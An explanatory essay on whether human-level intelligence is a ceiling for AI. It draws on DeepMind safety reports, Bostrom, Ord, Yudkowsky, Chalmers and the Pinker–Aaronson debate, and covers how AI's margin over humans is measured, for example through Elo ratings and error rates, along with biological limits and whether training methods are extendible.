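# Is human-level intelligence a ceiling for AI?

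## What a human-level ceiling would mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already outperform people at some mental tasks and fall short at others. Progress might level off near the ability of capable people, or it might continue to superintelligence, a system that far exceeds people across virtually all cognitive tasks. In this debate, a ceiling is a level of capability that a system cannot exceed, or can exceed only negligibly, for a reason that someone can state. Without a stated reason, a plateau in progress could be temporary.

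Forecasts that AI "will reach human level" don't settle whether that level is a ceiling, because a system could stop there or go past it. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) think AI is unlikely to stop near human level, at least when groups of AI systems work together. They also expect the first system that matches a typical person on most tasks to already beat people on many of them, because current models surpass people in many respects but lack generality.

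### Which people

Human level means performance equal to that of people on the same task, so whether it is a ceiling for AI depends on which people are used for comparison. Genewein and colleagues use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. That standard is modest, because a system that never exceeded it would do worse than most professionals at their own work.

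*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), also from Google DeepMind, sets out a safety approach for a more capable system, one that matches at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Its "no human ceiling" assumption is that AI will not stop improving once it matches the most capable human for a given task. The best chess player and the best organic chemist are different people, so even if AI did stop at the best human level on every task, it would be more broadly capable than any person has ever been.

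A large organised group sets a still higher standard, since organisations build airliners and run particle accelerators, which no individual could do. Genewein and colleagues place superintelligence above this level. Their definition excludes AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because each is superhuman in a single domain. Their working bar is that the system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology, textbooks and other cultural resources of 2010. The experts' effort would total some hundreds of thousands of years of work, roughly that of an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. The system should also finish at least ten times faster, which means within about a year.

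The bar includes a date because people can do more with better tools. In the extreme case, they could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it for the answer, but ten years with 2010 technology would not be enough for that. Genewein and colleagues considered another definition, under which a system counts as superintelligent if adding a large group of people to it makes virtually no difference to its performance. They set it aside partly because people may be able to extend their own abilities a long way with AI, which could put the bar much higher.

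Suppose a future system equals the best living researcher in every field and improves no further. It would be far more capable than the median adult but would probably lose to a coordinated field of twenty thousand specialists. Two observers could agree on all these facts, yet one could call this a human-level ceiling and the other could call it superhuman. Genewein and colleagues concede that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks, but not above it, would arguably be a form of superintelligence between their two definitions.

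### Speed, numbers and quality

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways a system can exceed people in *Superintelligence* (2014): speed, collective and quality superintelligence.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. Bostrom's example, quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence*, is an emulation (a working copy of a brain in software) that runs ten thousand times faster than the original. It would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Five hours at that speed equal 50,000 hours of ordinary thought, or between five and six years without sleep, so the emulation wouldn't need better thoughts than a person could have.

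A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that work together. The nearest existing examples are companies, governments and academic fields, according to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's chapter with added notes. Such a system improves when it gains members or organises them better, but it needs tasks that can be split into parts. In an example from the notes, a person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel would find it only a little sooner than one.

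Numbers matter more for AI than for people because software is easy to copy. Genewein and colleagues imagine millions or billions of copies of a human-level system, each running orders of magnitude faster than a person. They find it hard to argue that this would fall short of superintelligence, even though each copy stays at human level. Shah and colleagues similarly argue that existing human abilities could lead to qualitatively new results if machines exercised them at much larger scale and speed. However, human groups benefit from the diversity of their members as well as from parallel work, and copies of one system may share the same blind spots. Genewein and colleagues regard it as an open question how much a group of near-identical models gains from cooperation.

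Quality superintelligence is the hardest of these to picture. Such a system can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all, but it need not be any faster at the work they can do. Bostrom compares this difference to the gap between humans and other animals. A dog whose brain ran ten thousand times faster would still not prove a theorem. Quality is also harder to quantify than speed, because "ten times better" has no meaning without a scale, such as the Elo ratings that measure playing strength in chess.

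Most arguments for a human-level ceiling concern quality, since it is hard to see why a program that thinks as well as a person could never run faster or in more copies. Bostrom argues that although each form of superintelligence is directly good at different tasks, any of them could eventually produce the others and so do the same tasks indirectly. For example, a very fast researcher of human quality could spend its time designing a better mind. This makes a ceiling on quality harder to defend, because it would last only if such efforts also failed.

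### How developers train a language model

Where a system's abilities come from is relevant to where they might stop. The leading general-purpose systems are language models, which are programs with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Developers first train the model to predict text, most of it written by people. They have the model assign probabilities to the next word or word fragment in a passage, then adjust the parameters slightly to make the one that came next more probable. They repeat this over an enormous body of text. The result, called a base model, has learned much of what people know because that knowledge helps to predict what they write.

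After training a model to predict text, developers teach it to follow instructions. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training adjusts it towards the attempts that scored well. A task might be a mathematics problem with a known answer, or a program that must pass a set of tests. Genewein and colleagues report that over the past year these later stages, which often use synthetic reinforcement-learning tasks and carefully selected data, have started to match and exceed text prediction in the computation they use. After all this training, the parameters normally stay fixed while people use the model.

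That shift is relevant because text prediction rewards a model for matching what people wrote, while reinforcement learning rewards whatever scores well, including methods no person would have chosen. But reinforcement learning needs a reliable score. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that much recent progress has relied on tasks with automatically checkable answers, and that performance may plateau where no such check exists, even with unlimited computation. A system could then far surpass people in mathematics but remain near their level in work that only human judgement can grade.

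Extra computation also helps when a trained model is answering a question. The model can write out a long chain of intermediate reasoning, produce many answers and select one, consult documents, or run other programs. If it has a one per cent chance of solving a problem on each independent try, a hundred tries give it about a 63 per cent chance of at least one correct solution. Something must then recognise the correct one, and more tries don't help if the chance on each is zero. Shah and colleagues cite work on programming problems in which each tenfold increase in attempts raised the rate of correct solutions by about the same amount. They also cite experiments with AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, in which a researcher could trade computation during training for computation during play and keep the same playing strength. A trained model's ability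 therefore depends on how much computation its user gives it.

### What could stop a system

Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, studies what happens when AI systems help to build better AI systems. He treats a ceiling as a horizontal line that the curve of capability over time cannot cross. The simplest equation with such a line is the one for logistic growth:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

Here A is capability, k sets the pace of growth and K is the height of the ceiling. While A is small compared with K, growth looks exponential. At one per cent of the ceiling, for example, the second term reduces the growth rate by only one per cent. As A approaches K, the two terms cancel and growth stops. The early part of the curve therefore gives very little information about where the ceiling is. The equation doesn't place K at human level either, so a claim that it is there has to rest on some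 fact about the world.

Ord distinguishes a ceiling from a limit on the rate of improvement. If every round of AI research takes some minimum time, growth may become steadily exponential or linear, but it continues. For some years, people could mistake slow progress past the best human performers for a ceiling.

He lists six places where capability might level off:

- Intelligence itself has limits. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to gain knowledge, could lose a game whose rules favoured its opponent, and might face chaotic events that it could not predict.
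- Intelligence per unit of resource has limits. The best possible mind built from one solar system has one star to draw on, out of some 200 billion in the galaxy.
- The hardware may run out of room, since the best possible silicon chip may lie far below what physics permits.
- The algorithms may do the same. The best possible neural network, the type of program behind today's models, may make much poorer use of a given amount of computation than some other design would.
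- The training data may lack information that a skill requires, especially knowledge that people do not put into words and context that they take for granted.
- Improvement may stall earlier than any of these because of weaknesses in the system that began the process.

For some simple tasks, the limit of intelligence itself is at human level. A careful adult never loses at noughts and crosses, and no machine can improve on that. For more complex tasks, the limit depends on the task and has no particular connection with the human brain. Ord's limit per unit of resource is far higher than human level, since he compares a mind with the resources of one star to a mind with those of a galaxy.

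The hardware, the algorithms and the weaknesses of an early system could each limit AI at any level, including below human level. Genewein and colleagues describe a fairly broad consensus that the current approach needs additions, such as the ability to keep learning after training, to reach even their median standard. If one of these limits matched the ability of the best people, it would be by accident, and the limit would apply to only one way of building AI. A new kind of chip or training method could remove it. People could also deliberately halt progress at human level, for example through regulation, but the halt would last only as long as they chose to maintain it.

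Training data is different, because people produced most of it. If a model can only recombine the concepts in its training text, then the data limits it to the current level of human thought. Genewein and colleagues discuss one version of this idea as the "abstraction barrier", the hypothesis that systems trained on human concepts cannot form fundamentally new ones. Scoring poses a related difficulty, because developers need feedback that stays accurate when a system's work is better than its graders'. Either mechanism would explain why a ceiling would be at human level in particular. However, the abstraction barrier might limit only individual systems, and Genewein and colleagues think that many such systems working together could still get well past it.

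## Measuring how far a machine is above human level

A claim that AI could exceed people "by a large margin" requires a scale for measuring that margin. A ranking can show that one chess player is better than another, but not how much better. Ord points out that researchers could agree on the ranking of every AI system and still disagree about which numbers to give them. Chess is a good example of the problem because it has an established rating system and machines overtook the best players long ago.

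### Chess ratings

The chess program Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and programs have kept improving since. Shah and colleagues put the best program of 2024 at an Elo rating of 3643. The highest rating any person has reached is 2882, which Magnus Carlsen achieved in 2014. The gap is 761 points, and in the Elo system the gap between two players determines the score that the stronger one should expect per game:

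E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Here D is the gap in rating points and E is the expected score, where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. For equal players, D is zero and E is ½. With a gap of 761, the exponent is −1.90 and the power of ten is about 0.0125, so E is 1/1.0125, or about 98.8 per cent. This is an expected score, although Shah and colleagues describe it as an expected win rate. A program that won 97.6 per cent of its games and drew the rest would have the same score.

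The size of this margin is less clear. The program's rating is 26 per cent higher than Carlsen's, but that percentage is meaningless because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. If every rating went up by 1,000 points, the predicted results of games would stay the same, but the program's lead would fall to 20 per cent.

Ord treats Elo as a version of a more fundamental measure, the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each player a strength. The odds that one player beats another equal the ratio of their strengths. An Elo rating is the logarithm of this strength, adjusted to resemble an older chess rating system, so a 400-point lead means ten times the strength. The program's 761-point lead makes its Elo rating 26 per cent higher, but it means the program has about 80 times the strength and odds of about 80 to 1 of winning.

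The choice of scale also affects how progress looks. Chess programs have gained Elo points at a roughly steady rate, which some papers describe as linear improvement. The same progress is exponential when measured by strength. Ord finds it unclear which description is better, so a claim that AI is slowing down or speeding up as it passes human level means little unless it specifies the scale.

The figure of 80 to 1 is also uncertain because Carlsen earned his rating against other people, while the program's rating comes from a list on which programs play one another. Elo ratings compare players within one pool, so adding 200 points to every program's rating would not change any prediction about games between programs. If the program list is 200 points too high relative to the human one, the true odds are about 25 to 1 and the program's expected score is 96.2 per cent. If it is 200 points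 too low, the odds are about 250 to 1 and the expected score is 99.6 per cent. The program list would have to be more than 761 points too high for Carlsen to be the stronger player.

### Tasks with a top score

On some tasks, such as noughts and crosses, people already perform perfectly, so there is no margin to measure. English draughts also has an upper limit, but it is above the best human play. *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020), by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, dates superhuman play to 1994 and perfect play to 2007. It treats perfect play as the end of progress, but notes that a program might still do better against imperfect opponents. For example, a program that never loses could learn to set more traps that people fall into.

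Tests with a maximum mark can hide a margin that does exist. If two systems answer every question correctly, the test cannot distinguish them, even if one could solve far harder problems. Differences also look small just below the maximum, as these illustrative figures show:

| Share of tasks correct | Errors per 1,000 tasks | Average tasks per error | Negative log of error rate (base 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
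| 90% | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 99% | 10 | 100 | 2 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 1,000 | 3 |
| 100% | 0 | no limit | no limit |

If a person gets 95 per cent of the tasks right and a machine gets 99.9 per cent, the machine's score is about 5 per cent higher, but the person makes 50 times as many errors. In *Performance Trends in AI*, Constantin (2017) first described progress in image recognition as slowing down, then withdrew the claim after recognising that accuracy was flattening because it was close to 100 per cent. The negative log of the error rate had risen roughly in a straight line from 2010 to 2016, apart from a jump in 2012 when researchers introduced deep learning.

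A scale with no maximum can exaggerate a difference. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, an engineering measure of how long a system runs before it makes a mistake. If a system becomes perfectly reliable at a task on a certain date, its mean time between failures becomes infinite on that date, while its accuracy only reaches 100 per cent. The infinite value means that the system makes no mistakes at that task, not that it is infinitely intelligent.

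Ord applies the same reasoning to the time horizon, a widely used measure from the research organisation METR. It is the length of task that an AI system has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the routine professional computer work in METR's tests. The system might still be uncreative or need many examples to learn, and another system might solve much harder problems with less computation. METR's tasks only go up to 16 hours of human work, and it advises against using them to estimate longer time horizons.

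If a test is too easy to show how far a machine is above human level, testers can set harder problems, provided that someone can still mark the answers. They can also measure how much effort people would need to match the machine's result, as Genewein and colleagues do in their definition of superintelligence.

### From "village idiot" to Einstein

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of AI, made the best-known claim about the width of the human range. In his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*, he argues that people picture intelligence as a line from the "village idiot" to Einstein because they only deal with other people. His own line has a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein close together near the left end, and continues far to the right.

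Yudkowsky places Einstein close to the village idiot on a scale of intelligence, and a chimpanzee far below both, because of the design of their brains. Both men have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and the genetic differences between them may be minor. He thinks either man differs far more in design from a chimpanzee. Readers have concluded from this scale that there is a great deal of room above Einstein, and that an AI system that reached the bottom of the human range would soon pass the top.

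The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and told Yudkowsky that Einstein should be far off to the right. Readers of Overcoming Bias, the blog where the essay first appeared, objected that the line had no units. One asked whether Einstein was 20 per cent smarter than him, three times smarter or ten times smarter, and suggested that each answer could be correct on some scale. Another argued that the positions depend on which abilities count most. If vision and navigation count most, people and chimpanzees are close together and the mouse is not far behind. If language counts most, Einstein is near the average person and the chimpanzee is well below both. If theoretical physics is the standard, Einstein is far ahead, and the average person is level with the chimpanzee and the mouse.

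Anna Salamon, another commenter, said the diagram combined two scales, one for the effort needed to design a mind and one for what a mind can accomplish. The gap between chimpanzees and people is plainly larger than any gap among people on the first scale, because evolution took far longer to produce it. The comparison is less obvious on the second. Yudkowsky accepted the distinction but doubted that the two scales would differ as much as his critics thought. He also objected to measuring ability by achievements, because two identical copies of Einstein would have the same ability but very different achievements if one did physics and the other spent his life in an asylum.

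In chess, how far the best program is above human level depends heavily on the choice of scale. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a beginner at an Elo rating of about 800. Carlsen's record is 2,082 points higher, and the best program of 2024 is another 761 points above that, if human and computer ratings are comparable. On the Elo scale, the human range covers about 73 per cent of the distance from beginner to program, which resembles Hofstadter's picture. On the strength scale, Carlsen is about 160,000 times as strong as the beginner and the program is about 80 times as strong as Carlsen, so the human range covers little more than 1 per cent of the distance, which resembles Yudkowsky's picture.

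### How long AI took to cross the human range

The claim that AI would cross the human range quickly is easier to test than the diagram, because time has an agreed unit of measurement. According to AI Impacts, chess programs took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman level, and draughts programs took about 38. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) reports more than 30 years for Go. AI Impacts (2020) also found that StarCraft programs took about 20 years to go from beginner to high professional level.

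Programs crossed the range of human performance much faster in image classification. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) examined a task that allows five guesses at what a picture shows. Programs took over 14 years to match an untrained person, then three more to match a trained one.

How long a machine takes to cross the human range also depends on where one sets the bottom of that range. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) notes that Go programs went from never having won a fair game against a professional to beating Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, within about six months. This is compatible with the figure of more than 30 years, because professionals occupy only the top of the range. A discussion titled *How Broad Is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?* similarly argues that on many tasks the typical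 practitioner is much closer to a complete beginner than to the best in the world.

The crossings took decades, which is puzzling if human brains are so similar. Slate Star Codex reports an explanation from Katja Grace of AI Impacts, who suggests that much of the variation among people comes from harmful mutations, so that less able brains are slightly damaged versions of one design. A worn engine shares nearly all its parts with a new one, but an inventor who had matched the worn engine's power with a different design might still need years to match the new one's. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* also accepts that human brains are very similar but denies that AI must therefore cross the human range very quickly. This weakens the argument for a fast crossing, but not the argument that there is room above Einstein. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* concludes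 that the human range is substantial compared with the space below it, and explicitly leaves aside how far the space above it extends.

In chess, Go and draughts, programs spent decades within the human range and then surpassed the best players, so their slow progress through that range does not suggest a ceiling either. Chess programs had gained about 11 further years of improvement by 2020.

Language models have moved faster in some fields. According to Shah and colleagues, the 2020 model GPT-3 could do basic arithmetic, and the 2024 model o1 ranked among the top 500 students in the United States in a qualifying round for the national mathematics olympiad. In the summer of 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Progress from basic arithmetic to the top of a school competition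 took about five years, although the best adult mathematicians are a higher standard.

Years are also an imperfect measure, because developers don't use the same resources every year. Shah and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024. At that rate, it grows about a thousandfold in five years. A crossing that once took decades because it depended on better hardware could now take a few years, even if it required the same increase in computation.

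Yudkowsky has since acknowledged that he underestimated how long AI would take to get from the apparent level of the village idiot to that of Einstein. He added that language models had arguably reached the village idiot's level only in 2024, and that he had not changed his mind about the space above Einstein's.

### Whether intelligence is a single quantity

In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022), published by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, the psychologist Steven Pinker rejects the idea that intelligence can be measured along a single line. He defines intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment, so the same basketball strategy can be intelligent for a team that wants to win and stupid for one that wants to lose. He concludes that there are "as many intelligences as there are goals and environments", and he expects better and better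 gadgets rather than a superintelligence.

If Pinker is right, some familiar predictions, such as that intelligence will grow exponentially, lose their meaning. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* points out that a graph of such growth needs an axis that ranks all intelligences. Without that ranking, something else, such as computing power, may be growing exponentially, but intelligence is not.

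IQ tests are one possible scale. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern as a general factor, g. Sarah Constantin asked whether g could still make sense well beyond the human range. Pinker answered that it could not, in a reply Aaronson published in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* He defends g as a measure of differences among people, but he regards it as a statistical summary, like a consumer magazine's overall rating for cars. Cars with better engines may also tend to have better sound systems, but the rating does not explain how either one works.

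Since the 1970s, computers have been able to recall strings of digits far better than any person, using only a few lines of code, but this did not help them drive cars. A machine can have one ability without another that usually accompanies it in people, so a high score on one test is weak evidence of a machine's other abilities.

Aaronson admits that he has no definition of general intelligence and offers an example instead. He imagines an AI that thinks exactly as Einstein did, but a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would arrive at special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. He then adds thousands of equally fast copies of other great thinkers and argues that this group would become the leading intellectual force on Earth, whether or not anyone could define what it had more of.

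Pinker replied that Einstein was no genius in many areas. Einstein's remedy for the threat of war was a world government, and Pinker argued that a machine that gave such advice in seconds would not deserve to be called superintelligent. He also doubted that speed alone would do much for science. But Aaronson's example still shows the narrower point that a group of minds could think a thousand times faster than people, even without an agreed scale for the quality of thought.

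To measure quality, Aaronson proposed imagining a mind that surpassed the mathematician John von Neumann in understanding and insight by as much as von Neumann surpassed an average person. By this stage Pinker allowed that people might recognise a superintelligence if they saw one, but he said they would also recognise Superman, and that doesn't make Superman possible. Aaronson answered that a nineteenth-century sceptic could have dismissed the computer in the same way, as a fantasy device that handled letters, music and difficult sums. They now disagreed less about what "superintelligence" means than about what engineers can build.

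Later systems have weakened Pinker's forecast of separate gadgets. Shah and colleagues describe a clear trend towards general-purpose models. They cite GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 as single systems with basic competence in programming, mathematics and image comprehension, often without special adaptation to each task. Pinker's view that intelligence is a collection of mechanisms could still be right, since one system can contain many of them.

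Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares accept much of the objection. In *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, they say it is not. They agree that more hardware may not always produce a smarter system and that greater intelligence may not always bring greater power. But they argue that animal intelligence is not a single quantity either, that people still far outperform chimpanzees, and that a similar gap could open between AI and people. The comparison shows that a large gap does not require a single scale, but it cannot show that anyone will build an AI that far above people.

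The definition of superintelligence does not need a single scale, because each task can have its own, such as Elo ratings for chess or error rates for image recognition. If a system is ahead of humans on every task, it is ahead overall however the tasks are weighted, and the weights affect only the size of its lead. If it is ahead on most tasks and behind on a few, the weights can also decide whether it ranks above humans. Any single score therefore depends on a judgement about which tasks matter. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, for example, averages performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler ones more weight.

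## The case that human level is not a special point

Chess programs met no obstacle at the level of the best human player. The argument that AI in general will meet none either has four premises:

1. Biology limits human ability through the energy a brain can use, the size of the skull, the speed of nerve signals and the length of one lifetime.
2. Digital systems do not have these limits.
3. A mind without them could do things that people cannot do, rather than only the same things faster.
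4. No other barrier happens to lie at human level.

If all four are true, AI that reaches human level should continue past it. Biology and computer engineering provide plenty of evidence about the limits. It is harder to show that removing them produces better thinking, or that nothing else would keep AI from passing human level.

### The limits of a human brain

People look highly intelligent next to other animals. *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence* suggests instead placing human intelligence on a scale from zero to what is physically possible, and viewing the brain as a physical system that has to work within tight constraints.

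Energy is one constraint on the brain. The human brain makes up 2 per cent of body weight but uses 20 per cent of the available energy, according to *Resilience of compound action potential peaks to high‐frequency firing*, a study of the optic nerve in mice. In the study, thick nerve fibres coped with rapid firing better than thin ones, whose signals weakened. Thick fibres also carry signals faster, but they take up more room and use more energy, so a brain cannot have them everywhere. Even the fastest human nerve fibres carry signals at only about 100 metres per second, while light in an optical fibre travels about two million times faster.

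A larger skull would help only up to a point. *Brain death criterion and organ donation*, a German medical review, lists four factors that determine a brain's capacity to process information: the number of neurons in the cortex, how densely they are packed, the distance between them and the speed of the fibres that connect them. It reports that a whale's brain weighs about 3,600 grams but has fewer neurons than a gorilla's 480-gram brain.

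*Evolution of the human brain* describes a model of what would happen if primate brains grew but kept the same design. Growth beyond about 3,575 cubic centimetres, more than twice the volume of an average human brain, would make the brain less efficient. At about 8,750 cubic centimetres, the cortex and its connections would leave no room for anything else. In this model, modern humans have about two-thirds of the maximum processing power possible for a brain of this kind.

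This supports the claim that biology limits human ability, but it also raises the objection that the human brain might be hard to improve on. Evolution may have reached a local optimum, a design that any small change would make worse. However, the model assumes a fixed design, which engineers are free to change. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) adds that minds can vary in an enormous number of ways, which makes it less likely that every route to improvement is closed. Designers can also jump to a promising but very different design, while evolution has to get there through a series of animals that survive and reproduce. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had only recently reached an upper limit on intelligence. A brain optimized for survival on limited energy is also unlikely to be the best design for mathematics.

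People have one lifetime to learn and do not inherit their parents' knowledge. *An Introductory Review of Information Theory in the Context of Computational Neuroscience* (2011) reports Thomas Landauer's estimate that a person learns about two bits per second and, after forgetting, accumulates about two billion bits in a lifetime, or about 240 megabytes. Genewein and colleagues mention collections of training text that reach three trillion tokens, which are words or word fragments. Someone who read 250 words a minute for sixteen hours a day would need more than 300 lifetimes of eighty years to finish such a collection. This comparison also shows a weakness of current AI, because people become experts after reading a tiny fraction of that amount.

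Biology alone does not determine what people can do. Human brains have changed little over the past few thousand years, yet people have gained writing, mathematics and computers. Genewein and colleagues think culture has contributed much more than genes to the recent growth of human abilities. The first premise is therefore most accurate for one person without tools. But AI systems can also learn from human culture, so this correction does little to support the idea of a human-level ceiling.

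### What changes in a digital system

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital intelligence, which the table below compares with their human equivalents. The reading and speech rates come from *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026). The working memory figure is the psychologist George Miller's 1956 estimate of seven items, plus or minus two, which *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019) cites.

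| Advantage | Digital system | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Takes in several books in seconds | Reads at 28 to 45 bits per second and speaks at about 39 |
| Internal processing speed | Runs faster, or does more in parallel, on better hardware | Has nerve fibres with a fixed top speed |
| Working memory and memorisation | Can hold far more at once, and has already memorised large parts of the internet | Holds about seven items in mind |
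| Moving between machines | Can move to a faster or more efficient computer, possibly while running | Depends on one brain |
| Exact copying | Can start, stop and restore copies that include everything the original has learned | Takes years to train a successor |
| Sharing of experience | Can learn from recordings of what other copies did, or combine their learning directly | Passes on knowledge through speech, writing and demonstration |

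The difference in output may be even larger than the table shows. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that a person's senses take in about a billion bits per second, while behaviour expresses only about ten. The figure of ten is contested. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that it measures how quickly a person determines the outcome of a task. In typing, for example, the choice of key counts as information because it changes the text. All the estimates come from people acting through their own bodies and a fixed interface such as a keyboard, so the results may partly reflect the interface rather than the speed of thought.

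These advantages grow as computing improves. People benefit from better computers too, but their brains do not get faster. Genewein and colleagues estimate that "effective compute", which combines the amount of hardware with the efficiency of the programs that run on it, grows about tenfold a year. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation, spending on hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and algorithms become about 3 times as efficient. Multiplying these gives 11.25, which they round down. Ten years at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion, although they stress that each factor is uncertain and the trend may not last.

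Digital systems still have limits of their own. Genewein and colleagues note that analogue computation could in principle use less energy, and that a digital system has to convert signals whenever it senses or acts on the physical world. Current models also struggle with very long tasks and reliable planning. A system that learns from another's recorded experience can draw the wrong lesson, because the recording shows what the other system did but may not show why.

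The computer scientist Neil Lawrence argues that a biological limit may be useful. People can think much more than they can communicate, so they have to compress what they know into simple concepts and build detailed models of what others are thinking. A machine that can transmit everything has less need to do this and may never learn how. If he is right, removing the limit could remove one source of good thinking. Genewein and colleagues reply that models trained on human data seem able to reason with human concepts, but say it is unclear whether that is enough.

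### Whether more computation gives better thinking

Thinking for longer in the same way does not necessarily produce better results. A weak mathematician with unlimited time might only fill more pages with failed attempts. Genewein and colleagues accept a version of this point, noting that brute-force search, which tries every possibility, fails in almost every realistic domain, including chess. Strong chess programs examine only a small part of the possible continuations and depend on choosing those well. Similarly, a language model's performance soon levels off as it is given more computation to answer a question.

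Some human limits affect more than speed. Suppose a problem has twenty parts that all influence one another. A person who can hold seven items in mind has to write the parts down or group them into larger units. Experts learn to do this well in their own fields, but grouping is hard when the parts don't separate cleanly. A system that could consider all twenty together might notice a connection that people would miss. This is a plausible argument rather than an experimental result.

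There is firmer evidence that training can turn extra computation into better judgement. The game-playing program AlphaZero did this in a repeated cycle:

1. A neural network suggested promising moves and estimated who was winning.
2. A search used those suggestions to look ahead, and usually found better moves than the network had suggested.
3. Training adjusted the network so that it would suggest the better moves immediately.
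4. The next search started from the improved network and could find better moves still.

AlphaZero's initial evaluation of a position improved with each cycle of search and training, until the program could beat any human player. Genewein and colleagues suggest that language models could improve similarly if developers used extra computation to produce better answers and then trained the next model on them. The cycle worked for AlphaZero because the rules of the game determined who had won. Without a reliable score, a search could settle on bad answers, and training would teach the model to repeat them.

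AI can also have skills that are not faster versions of human ones. Shah and colleagues point out that a system could work directly with forms of information that people don't naturally understand. Their example is AlphaFold, which they credit with an intuitive understanding of proteins far beyond any person's. People evolved to recognise faces and throw objects, but not to see how a chain of amino acids would fold.

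Chalmers distinguishes speed from intelligence, so in his argument a mind that only runs faster does not count as more intelligent. He adds that a limited gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would still have some of the effects of a much greater intelligence. The third premise is therefore true of only some tasks. More memory and computation improve a system's thinking where training can turn them into better judgement, but elsewhere they may only make it faster.

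### Whether the method can go further

Chalmers starts from human-level AI and asks what would happen next. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one as far above that person as the person is above a mouse. He argues that AI will lead to AI+ and that AI+ will lead to AI++. Only the first step matters for a ceiling at human level, and he calls it the extension premise. His argument for it is:

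1. If people create human-level AI, they will do so by an extendible method, which is one that they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems.
2. They will soon be able to extend that method.
3. The extended method will produce AI+.

He uses "soon" to mean within decades, unless disaster, lack of interest or deliberate prevention gets in the way. The second and third steps follow from the definition of "extendible", so the argument depends on the first.

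Some methods of producing human-level intelligence are not extendible, meaning that improving the method does not produce greater intelligence. Having children is one such method, since parents cannot have more intelligent children by getting better at reproduction. Brain emulation is another, because once a copy is accurate enough, greater accuracy does not make it more intelligent than the original. Chalmers expects that emulation would still help researchers find an extendible method, since they could run the copies faster, modify them and study how they work. By contrast, he thinks machine learning, artificial evolution and direct programming are extendible, because people can usually improve a program or a learning algorithm.

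Developers have built the leading AI systems through machine learning, and they keep extending the method. Shah and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. They also cite a study that found a training run in 2030 could feasibly use 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4's. Neither figure depends on how intelligent people are, so neither gives a reason to expect improvement to stop at human level.

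The weak point in Chalmers's argument is his definition of an extendible method, because developers might be able to improve a method easily until it reaches human level and then find that it goes no further. Text prediction looks a little like brain emulation in this respect, since a perfect imitation of human writers might be no more capable than the writers. Reinforcement learning is closer to being extendible because it rewards success rather than resemblance to people. Whether current methods are extendible therefore depends partly on how much training on human-produced data limits a model.

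Chalmers considers three ways to reject the extension premise. People might already be as intelligent as any system could be, they might be at a local maximum with no easy path upwards, or they might be unable to create anything more intelligent than themselves. He finds none of these very plausible but does not rule them out. A creator does not have to match what it creates, even if it is hard to see how someone could design a mind better than their own. Evolution produced human intelligence without having any intelligence, and the engineers who built Deep Blue could not have beaten Kasparov at chess.

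### DeepMind's "no human ceiling" assumption

In 2025, Shah and colleagues made "no human ceiling" one of the five assumptions behind Google DeepMind's approach to safety. They treat capabilities above human level as a serious possibility to prepare for, which requires less evidence than a firm prediction. If they are wrong, developers will have made some unnecessary preparations, whereas developers who wrongly assumed a ceiling might rely on human supervisors who could no longer understand the systems they were checking.

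Shah and colleagues support the assumption with three claims:

- AI has already exceeded human performance on several tasks.
- AI systems are becoming more general.
- There is no known principled reason for AI to stop improving when it matches the most capable people.

Shah and colleagues' examples of superhuman performance include chess, Go, the Japanese board game shogi, protein structure prediction and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, in which IBM's Watson beat two of the strongest human players in 2011. One objection is that success on narrow tasks proves little about general ability. They acknowledge that computers have long been better than people at arithmetic, and nobody took that as a sign of general intelligence. Games also have fixed rules and clear winners, unlike most problems people face.

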